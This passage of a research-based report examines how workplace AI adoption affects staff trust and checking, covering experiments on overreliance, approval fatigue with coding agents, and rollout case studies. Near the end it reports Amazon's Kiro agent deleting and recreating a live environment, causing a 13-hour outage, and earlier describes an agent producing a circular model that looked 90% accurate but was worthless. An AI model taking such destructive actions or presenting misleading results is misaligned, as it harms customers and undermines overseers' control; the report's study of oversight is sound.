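Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Another possibility is that better prompts drew more persuasive arguments for the wrong brand out of GPT-4. Many participants said in informal conversations that they found its reasoning very convincing. The training might also have encouraged people to hand over more of the work.

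Overconfidence in one's own prompting is also different from trust in the AI. A consultant could think GPT-4 is unreliable when most people use it and still believe she knows how to get a good answer from it. An employer that tracked only its staff's trust in the tool would miss this overconfidence.

The evidence that GPT-4 did harm on this task is stronger than the evidence that training added to the harm. If the three groups were about the same size, a gap of ten points between the two AI groups would arise by chance about one time in ten in a simple comparison. Candelon and colleagues say the result doesn't mean all training is ineffective. But there is no sign that the training reduced the harm, so the result gives little support for using a short course as a safeguard.

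The other 385 consultants were asked to invent a new shoe and plan how to sell it, a task that suited GPT-4. About 90% of those who used GPT-4 produced better work with it, and their scores were 40% higher than those of consultants without it. Each extra 10% of divergence from GPT-4's draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in how the work ranked. Some of this may reflect who chose to edit, but it looks like underreliance.

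Consultants at the same firm thus relied on the same tool too much for one task and too little for another. A programme that raised everyone's trust in GPT-4 would have helped the shoe designers and hurt the people advising the clothing company. The consultants needed to know whether GPT-4 was suited to their particular task, and they evidently didn't learn this from a general account of its limitations.

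GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably choose the right brand, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads consultants today. But people may still respond in the same way when today's agents give fluent wrong answers on other tasks.

### Learning new skills with ChatGPT

A later experiment at BCG, described in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, measured what people believed about the AI. Consultants attempted data science work outside their usual skills. One group had ChatGPT and 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to prompt it for technical problems. The other learned to use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Each person then did two of three 90-minute tasks, none of which ChatGPT could get right by itself: writing code to clean data, checking statistical work, and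 predicting football results.

Among the 487 people who finished both tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. An employer would reasonably call this programme a success.

But the same people ended up worse at judging what ChatGPT could do. After the tasks, Wiles and colleagues showed everyone seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. It could not solve four of them, including choosing the best move in a game of noughts and crosses and splitting a small bill between people who had bought different things. On all four, the ChatGPT group put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did, though the two groups had started with similar beliefs. The researchers had expected hours of practice to teach people where ChatGPT fails.

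These consultants had just used ChatGPT to write code that many of them couldn't have written alone. That was good evidence of how well ChatGPT codes, but they may have taken it as evidence of its general ability. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of using ChatGPT, because everyone in the group did both.

It is also unclear whether the inflated belief did any harm. Wiles and colleagues separately examined people who were overconfident from the start, defined as those who thought GPT-4 could solve at least four of five problems that it couldn't. ChatGPT helped them slightly less than others, but it still helped a great deal, and the researchers found no evidence that they did worse work. This is evidence against the idea that overtrust leads to errors.

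This result may not apply to agents that work alone. The data science tasks needed human input at several steps, so a consultant who overestimated ChatGPT still had to take part, whereas a clerk who overestimates the invoice agent can let it pay everyone overnight. The check also covers only the overconfidence people started with, so it doesn't show whether the extra overconfidence they gained would affect their later work.

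### Praise and warnings from an employer

Employers usually praise an agent and warn about it at the same time. For example, they announce that it will save everyone hours and put small print under the chat box saying that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI systems that organisations offer as their own, such as customer-service chatbots and employers' knowledge tools. It argues that marketing can suppress the scepticism a disclaimer is meant to raise. People who hear that a tool is reliable or already vetted may treat its answers as checked.

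This argument is plausible and close to the worry about adoption programmes, but the review cites no experiment in which an organisation's promotion made people check less. It calls the effect of a branded interface understudied, and most of the evidence it covers comes from related settings, such as search tools and quizzes.

The evidence on general warnings is better, and it suggests they have little effect. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no significant difference to how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, a message about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. If a sentence of caution has so little effect, a sentence of praise may too, which would fit what Barg-Walkow and Rogers found.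 But an adoption programme involves much more than a sentence of praise, and an employer shouldn't assume that a one-line warning cancels out months of promotion.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes doesn't help a clerk decide which invoices to check, but a warning about credit notes does. Some employers go further and let trainees encounter the failures themselves.

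The review also distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance but few measured scepticism, so it is hard to say what goes wrong when a warning fails. The medical students who took ChatGPT's advice despite the warning may never have doubted it, or may have doubted it and done nothing. People may also check an answer and still miss the mistake. An employer would need a different remedy in each case.

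### When experience corrects an inflated belief

In Barg-Walkow and Rogers' experiments, a day's use corrected people's exaggerated belief about the aid, while hours of practice made the consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues more wrong about ChatGPT. One difference is that the first group judged the aid on the job they had been using it for, while the consultants judged ChatGPT on unrelated problems. More generally, experience can correct an inflated belief only if the AI's mistakes are frequent and visible, and people learn about them soon and connect them to the AI.

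#### Frequent mistakes

People rely on an AI less when they see it fail more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The researchers then asked what each person would pay for a chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

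Bids fell by only six cents, although the expected winnings from using the tool fell by 20, from 45 cents (a 90% chance of winning 50 cents) to 25 cents (a 50% chance). However, people had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their ability to write them well.

Rare mistakes are harder to learn from, even when they are expensive. Suppose an agent makes one £20,000 mistake in every 2,000 payments. That costs £10 per payment on average, so a £2 check that always found the mistake would be well worth making. But a clerk who handles 100 payments a week would wait 20 weeks, on average, to see a mistake, and until then she would have no experience of the agent failing.

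#### Visible mistakes

Jones and colleagues found that participants learned from an AI's record only when they saw the right answers. They suggest that much everyday AI use may lack this feedback and involve topics that people don't confidently understand themselves.

As the effect of the descriptions wore off in Mayer and colleagues' experiments, people's behaviour came to depend on the automation's false alarms. A false alarm interrupts people, whereas a failure to warn may go unnoticed. Similarly, a clerk will notice when the invoice agent wrongly flags an honest supplier, but not when it matches an invoice to the wrong order. She could end up thinking that the agent flags too many suppliers when its real fault is that it matches invoices incorrectly.

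Staff in an accounts department have to open the purchase order to find the right answer, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter supplies it. A clerk who believes the agent is reliable may stop opening purchase orders, find no more mistakes, and take this as proof that she was right. Too much trust can therefore sustain itself, much like the distrust that Lee and See described.

#### Prompt news of mistakes

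Even with prompt and complete feedback, people change their beliefs slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people made 30 choices each between answering a question themselves and letting an AI answer. After each question, they saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers compared the changes in these estimates with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief using new evidence.

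How much a new case should change a person's estimate of an AI's reliability depends on how firmly she holds that estimate. If she thinks the AI is right with probability *m*, as firmly as if she had already seen *n* cases, the next case should change her estimate by (*f* − *m*)/(*n* + 1), where *f* is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only about half this amount.

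Suppose the clerk believes that the agent is right 98% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it handle 100 invoices and get two wrong. One mistake should lower her estimate by about a percentage point, and one correct match should raise it by only 0.02 of a point. If she then learns that the agent got five of another 100 invoices wrong, her estimate of the error rate should rise to 7 in 200, or 3.5%, by Bayes' rule. Checking pays for itself at 3.3%, so she should start checking again. If she revises her estimate by only half as much, she will put the error rate at 2.75% and carry on without checking. Late news makes this worse, because she will go on accepting matches while she waits.

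These beliefs also affected behaviour. People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, even after the researchers controlled for participants' confidence in themselves. This link is stronger than the low correlations Patton and Wickens found between trust and dependence, perhaps partly because Biswas and colleagues asked about the AI's next answer rather than about trust in general.

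#### Mistakes traced to the AI

A mistake can change a clerk's opinion of the agent only if she blames the agent for it. Anthis and colleagues note that people who use generative AI are often unsure whether a failure was the tool's fault or their own. If a payment goes wrong, the clerk may think she uploaded a bad scan. Training in prompting could add to this confusion, since it teaches people that good results depend on good instructions. They may then respond to every failure by trying to write a better prompt.

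People also need to trace a mistake to the right part of the AI's work. The AI in Biswas and colleagues' experiment was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants had no reason to think its accuracy on one task would predict its accuracy on the next. Still, those whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher. A clerk who has seen an agent write excellent emails may therefore give it some undeserved credit when it starts matching invoices.

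#### When the AI changes

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) suggests that even immediate feedback isn't always enough. In the experiment, 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, when the split was 51 to 49. For each of 300 images, an automated assistant gave a recommendation, and people saw the right answer after responding. The assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

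Trust didn't follow reliability in either group. People who began with the perfect assistant reported more trust throughout the experiment, even over the last 50 images, when their assistant was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect.

This conflicts with the results of Jones and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues, who found that people do learn from feedback. Part of the difference may come from the question Holland and Neyedli used. They asked people how far they agreed that they could trust the system, and someone might notice more mistakes but keep giving the same answer. The AI's reliability also changed gradually in their experiment, whereas it stayed steady in the other two. People's accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which Holland and Neyedli took as a sign of complacency. Relying on the assistant might also have been sensible, because on images this closely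 matched, even a 60% reliable assistant could be more accurate than a person working alone.

Like Chappell's experiment, this one suggests that people who see a machine perform well at first can keep trusting it long after it becomes unreliable. A pilot on easy tasks would then be riskier than an enthusiastic launch message, whose effect tends to wear off. Staff may also be slow to notice when an update makes an agent worse.

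### Which office work provides the evidence

Much office work doesn't routinely give people good evidence about an agent, though some does. The following examples are hypothetical, and the details would vary between employers.

| The agent's mistake | Who is likely to notice | When | Would the person who relied on the agent find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails an automatic test | The programmer | Within minutes | Yes |
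| An email to an address that doesn't exist | The sender | Within minutes | Yes |
| A payment that is too small | The supplier | Days or weeks later | Only if the complaint reaches the clerk who approved it |
| A payment made twice | An auditor | Months later, if at all | Perhaps |
| A contract summary that omits a clause | A lawyer, if there is a dispute | Years later, if at all | Probably not |

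The experiments in which people quickly corrected their trust are most relevant to work like that in the first two rows of the table. A programmer whose agent writes faulty code will soon trust it less, whatever the launch message said. But she learns only about the faults that the tests can find. An agent might pass every test and still leave a security hole that nobody discovers until someone exploits it.

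The last two rows are more like the conversations in which Jones and colleagues withheld the right answers. Writing, research and analysis often belong in these rows, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the work with, and a reader who spots a weak argument may blame the person who sent it. People doing this kind of work could overestimate an agent for years.

People also usually see less of an agent's work than of a chatbot's. An agent may read 40 documents, discard 30 and send a message based on the rest, but the person sees only the message. If the agent wrongly discarded a document, the message may show no sign of the mistake.

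The size of an organisation also affects how well people can judge an agent. A clerk who handles every invoice from arrival to complaint will gradually form a fair picture of it. In a large company, separate teams approve payments, answer suppliers and deal with auditors. Together they may know about most of the agent's mistakes, but the people who decide whether to check its work hear about very few.

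## Why staff stop checking

A clerk who hears little about the invoice agent's mistakes still has to decide whether to open the purchase order for each invoice. She may stop because checking no longer seems worth her time, or she may intend to check but let her attention drift to other work. Better information could correct a mistaken belief about the agent, but it may do little to keep her from getting distracted.

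### When a check is worth making

The earlier example of a £2 check assumed that checking always reveals a mistake. Real checks miss some, so a check is worth making when

(1 − *r*) × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is how reliable the clerk thinks the agent is, *q* is the chance that a check catches a mistake, *L* is the cost of a mistake that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the agent also handles building contractors' invoices, which run to dozens of lines. A check costs £10 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of mistakes, and a mistake that gets through costs £400. The agent is right 95% of the time on these invoices, so a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £400 = £16, and the clerk should make it. If she believes the agent is right 98% of the time, a check seems worth only £6.40, so she stops checking.

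Each invoice costs the company an average of £14 with checks (£10 for the check and £4 for the mistakes it misses) and £20 without them. Over 1,000 invoices, the clerk's three-point error costs the company an extra £6,000 and lets 50 mistakes through instead of 10.

Checking is no longer worthwhile once she thinks the agent is more than 96.9% reliable. A launch event that raised her estimate by 11 points, from 85% to 96%, would leave her checking every invoice, while one that raised it by 2 points, from 96% to 98%, would end the checks. Real people don't switch this abruptly, but thresholds may be one reason why Patton and Wickens found such a loose link between trust and dependence.

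Checking also shows the clerk how good the agent is, a benefit the formula leaves out. This matters most at the start of a rollout, when she has the least evidence. Even if a check seems worth only £6.40, she might sensibly do some to find out whether the 98% figure is right.

### Who pays for the mistakes

The company bears the £400 loss. The clerk does all the checking, but if she misses an error, she only has the trouble of sorting out the payment and perhaps some blame. Suppose these consequences matter to her half as much as the loss matters to the company. A check is then worth £8 to her but costs her £10, so she stops checking even though she knows that the agent is wrong 5% of the time. She would keep checking only if the consequences mattered to her at least 62.5% as much as the loss matters to the company.

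Usage targets can have the same effect, depending on what they count. A clerk can meet a target for log-ins and still check everything. But if her bonus depends on how many of the agent's matches she accepts each day, every check takes time she could have spent accepting more. The table includes this lost bonus at an assumed £7 a check.

| The clerk's situation | What a check seems worth to her | What it costs her | Does she check? | Company's cost per invoice with checks | Without checks |
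|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, feels the full loss | £16 | £10 | Yes | £14 | £20 |
| Believes the agent is 98% reliable | £6.40 | £10 | No | £14 | £20 |
| Accurate belief, feels half the loss | £8 | £10 | No | £14 | £20 |
| Accurate belief, loses £7 of bonus per check | £16 | £17 | No | £14 | £20 |
| Accurate belief, catches only 40% of mistakes | £8 | £10 | No | £22 | £20 |

In the last row, the clerk is right to stop checking, because her checks miss so much that they cost the company more than they save. The company should help her check better or give the job to someone else. In the three rows above, the clerks stop when the company would want them to continue, but only one of them trusts the agent too much. The other two would show no problem on a trust survey.

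Deadlines make checks harder to fit in because staff have less time. Sometimes a delay would hurt the company too. Paying a contractor without a check may be sensible if they will walk off the site unless the money arrives today. But if a manager picked the deadline because it was a round number, the clerk will skip checks that the company needed.

Software developers describe both kinds of pressure. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." This person still planned to test the result before releasing it, but would catch only the faults that a quick test reveals.

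*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly tended to feel more pressure to keep up with other people, although the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.21). One developer complained that the AI created more work than it solved and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

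The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable, so that they feel more of the loss, makes them check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case an employer couldn't produce the same result by announcing that staff are responsible for whatever the agent does.

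### When delegation suits the worker but not the employer

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict of interest mathematically. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI. If she delegates, she also chooses how much effort *s* to put into checking, and if she finds a mistake, she redoes the task by hand. Her net gain from checking is

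(1 − *p*ₐ) × (*V* × *p*_w − *C*_w) × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

where *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI succeeds, *φ*(*s*) is the chance that her effort reveals a mistake, and *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of that effort. The middle bracket is what finding a mistake is worth to her. A success is worth *V* more to her than a failure, but she repairs the mistake successfully only with probability *p*_w, and doing so costs her *C*_w. The formula is thus the clerk's rule with the cost of repairs added.

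In the model's main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success rather than a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. If a worker is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking is never worthwhile, she either does the task by hand or delegates it without checking. Delegating saves her 2 units of effort but loses her 1.4 from the lower chance of success, so she delegates. The employer gains 0.6 from her saved effort but loses 2.6 from the lower chance of success. This leaves the employer 2 units worse off, even though she judged the AI's overall reliability correctly and acted sensibly.

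An employer can buy a more accurate AI, tell staff truthfully about the improvement, and get worse work from some of them. Suppose an employee is equally bad at spotting mistakes but can do the task by hand for 1 unit. With the original AI, she would lose 1.4 units by delegating and save only 1, so she does the work herself. If an upgrade raises the AI's success rate to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 by delegating, so she switches. The AI is still less accurate than she is, and the employer loses 1 unit overall.

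Huang and colleagues also consider workers with mistaken beliefs. Overestimating the AI leads more people to delegate when they shouldn't. Underestimating it has mixed effects. Suppose the worker who needs 2 units to do the task by hand thinks the AI succeeds only 60% of the time. She expects to lose 2.1 by delegating, so she keeps doing the task herself, as her employer would prefer. An adoption programme that corrected her belief would do harm. The same correction could help a worker who checks well, because she would start delegating and catch many of the AI's mistakes.

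Calibrated trust is therefore not enough to ensure good checking. The worker also has to be able to find mistakes and care enough to look for them.

In the model, checking could also disappear suddenly. In the simplest version, a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small change in the AI or in her skill can make her switch from careful manual work to delegating without any checks. Adding a penalty that grows as she delegates more makes the change more gradual. Limiting her time can also make her switch, because she may no longer be able to do the task by hand or check the AI's work thoroughly.

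In the model, a reward for checking reduces the problem. In the contractors' example, the clerk who feels half of the loss would check if offered £3 a check, because £8 plus £3 is more than £10. The company would then pay £17 an invoice, which is less than £20. But this works only if the employer can tell whether the clerk checked the invoice or just clicked through it.

These results are theoretical and use numbers chosen for illustration. Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI got 14 right by itself. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. This looks like the trade of accuracy for speed that the model describes, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

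### When attention drifts

Research on automation complacency suggests that people often miss failures they are supposed to be watching for, so a clerk who decides to check may still miss errors.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose system's reliability varied.

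Since some of the constant systems were unreliable, the steadiness of a system's record may have mattered as well as its accuracy. Employers usually want a consistent agent and would not choose an erratic one to keep staff alert, but clerks may watch an invoice agent less closely if it is right 95% of the time every week than if its accuracy varies from week to week.

People caught the system's failures very efficiently when watching it was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. Office workers are seldom in that position, because employers usually introduce an agent so that staff can spend time on other work. This creates the same divided attention that made people miss failures in the simulator.

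#### Missing failures without much trust

In *Automation*, Skitka told NASA about an experiment which suggests that people can become complacent about a machine they don't think is especially reliable. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid was imperfect but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

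The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18. Overlooking a problem because a machine doesn't flag it is called an omission error. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Acting on a machine's wrong instruction is called a commission error.

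Yet the students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. In a trust survey, they would have appeared to need more confidence in the aid, although they were already missing about two in five of the events it failed to announce. This weakens the idea that people stop checking mainly because they overestimate a machine's reliability.

Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, made more errors of both kinds. This analysis included only 39 students, so the correlations are imprecise, and making errors might have influenced students' answers about the aid. Skitka's text and table are also inconsistent about whether students who thought the aid was more reliable made more errors or fewer. Still, an employer might learn more by asking whether staff think the agent has taken over responsibility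 for mistakes than by asking whether they trust it.

The aid seems to have reduced the students' attention to the gauges without clearly improving their performance on the main task. They may have chosen to focus on the joystick instead, which could have been sensible because nothing terrible happened when they missed a gauge. But that should have made them better at keeping the target centred, and the two groups did not differ significantly on this.

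Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Total errors can fall even as the remaining ones become harder to notice. An employer would be right to keep such an aid unless the failures people now missed were much more serious than the ones it helped them catch.

#### Experience and memory

In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Ordinary practice with a machine that usually works consists mostly of cases in which paying attention made no difference. A clerk who has approved 5,000 correct matches has had very little practice at finding mistakes.

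An employer also can't rely on people to report whether they checked. The pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues sometimes remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, because they had expected to see it. A clerk could likewise sincerely but wrongly remember seeing that the purchase order matched. A record of which files she opened wouldn't prove that she had checked them either, because she might look at the right line and fail to take in what it says.

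### How reviewers change with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in how people review AI agents' work. They studied reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes that someone must approve before they take effect) that coding agents submitted to public projects on the website GitHub in 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

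In the first tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes and asked for corrections to 11.2%. In the last tenth, they approved 42.4% and asked for corrections to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision. Splitting each person's reviews into halves gives a smaller increase in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

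The median time between an agent's submission and the review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time the code waited for someone to open it. A reviewer could leave a change until the next morning and then approve it in ten seconds, so the longer times don't necessarily mean that reviewers worked more carefully.

Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less. But reviewers comment largely to point out problems, so if the code improved, someone who read it as carefully as before would also approve more and comment less.

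#### Did the code improve?

The main rival explanation is that the code improved, which would make it more reasonable for reviewers to check less. If the contractors' invoice agent improved from 95% to 99% reliability, a check would be worth only £3.20, and the clerk would be right to stop making it. All four main coding agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

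The researchers examined reviews by people who had dealt with more than one agent. If a single agent had improved, its approval rate should have risen more than the others'. If the reviewers had become less careful, approval rates should have risen for every agent. The table compares these reviewers with all the repeat reviewers of each agent.

| Coding agent | Change in approval rate, all repeat reviewers | Change among people who reviewed more than one agent |
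|---|---|---|
| Copilot | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |
| Devin | +3.8 points | +8.7 points |
| Codex | +1.8 points | +9.4 points |
| Cursor | −1.4 points | −10.3 points |

Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approvals for Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. Cursor doesn't fit this pattern, but its figure comes from only ten reviewers. Among all repeat reviewers, only Copilot's increase is clearly different from zero, as might happen if Copilot's code had improved. Yu and colleagues say the comparison has too little data to settle the question. Even equal increases could mean that all the agents improved at about the same time.

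The same pool of reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes in January but only 29.1% in June, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, although improvements to the agents should have shown up as an effect of the date. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of them had written 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

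Experience could also lead to better code. Someone who both assigns work to an agent and reviews it may learn which tasks suit it and how to describe them. She would then approve more of its work as she gained experience, regardless of the date, without doing anything wrong.

The study therefore shows that people approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, but not that they let more bad code through. Showing that would require knowing how many of the approved changes were faulty.

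### Approving what agents do

Agents take actions while they work, so their actions need checking as well as their finished output. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or connect to the internet. Its finished code might be perfect even though it deleted someone's data along the way. An invoice agent could match an order correctly but send the supplier's bank details to the wrong person.

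Reviewing the finished work carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about these actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. This was true of 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the most common safeguard, used by 63% of developers, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

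Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a developer doesn't need to study the fiftieth request to read a harmless file. But 21% often skipped close review when approving requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved most types of action less carefully than other developers.

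Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Hearing about a problem probably didn't make anyone careless, but the result suggests that employers can't count on warning stories to keep people alert.

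Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If an employer rewards people for delegating more, checks may weaken where they matter most.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another thought that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of having an agent.

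People relax their checking more for some requests than for others. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 70% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. This is roughly what the checking rule recommends, since a check is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. The rule works less well when someone misjudges which request is risky, and a person who is skimming may not notice that the fiftieth request differs from the first 49.

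Both surveys rely on self-reports, and many respondents may be unusually keen on agents or unusually worried about them. People who have stopped paying attention may also underestimate how much they miss. Still, the answers give employers reason to be cautious about approval records. If clerks approve 99% of an agent's requests, the agent may be excellent, or the clerks may be tired. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as proof of what a user wants.

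### Delegation, trust and the finished work

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a task that a software company had set for job applicants. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. They were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute.

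Without guidance, the agent tended to invent a measure of who would leave and then "predict" that measure from the same information it had used to create it. The resulting model appeared more than 90% accurate but was worthless. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Anyone who understood how the agent had built the measure could have spotted the problem, but the high accuracy score gave people little reason to check.

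Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task, but their solutions were more likely to be invalid. Those with more data science experience more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, so their work was less complete when time ran out. Because of the deadline, every check took time away from finishing the task, as in the clerk's rule.

People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and more satisfied, and found the task less demanding, but their work was no better. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as ideas to test, but the findings describe a problem that an adoption programme could easily make worse. A manager who rewarded finished work and high satisfaction would have favoured people who delegated heavily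 and trusted the agent. The manager would have had to examine the models closely to discover that many of them didn't work.

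## What happened in four rollouts

Nobody depended on the flawed models in Ma and colleagues' study, but an employer's mistakes with AI can affect customers or patients. Journalists and researchers have documented four rollouts in enough detail to examine who trusted the AI, what anyone had measured beforehand, and who could have caught an error. Only Amazon's involved an AI agent that could make changes by itself. The others involved a telephone bot, a hospital warning system and software that helps radiologists read breast scans.

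### Amazon

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. That November, two senior executives told engineers that Kiro was now the company's recommended AI development tool and that Amazon did not plan to support any more tools from outside companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Employees later told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), that Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely.

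A developer could meet that target by asking an AI one question every Monday, so it didn't require anyone to give an agent more freedom. It doesn't seem to have reflected great enthusiasm among staff either. Some employees told the newspaper that they still doubted the tools were useful for most of their work because of the risk of error. Engineers also objected to restrictions on Claude Code, a rival tool, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, but this suggests a preference for another AI rather than distrust of AI in general.

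#### The December interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, use to track their costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need that approval. Employees said the company treated AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions.

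Suppose an engineer makes a destructive mistake in one change in 1,000, and a second person catches nine in ten of those mistakes. One change in 10,000 then does damage. An agent working without the second person would have to be ten times as reliable as the engineer to be equally safe. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that anyone had measured how reliable Kiro was before giving it its permissions.

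#### Amazon's reply

Amazon published a reply the next day. It blamed the interruption on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not on AI. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

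Amazon described the interruption as an "extremely limited event". It affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, because it tries to learn from every incident, not because this one had a big impact.

Amazon also disputed the Financial Times's report of an earlier outage, which three employees had linked to Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot for programmers. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the earlier one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

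The two accounts of December are compatible. An engineer's permissions could have been too broad, and Kiro could have used them to delete something it should have left alone. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had done this. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage, but an employer that sets an agent's permissions is also deciding how much to rely on it. Amazon's new peer review brought a second person back into that decision.

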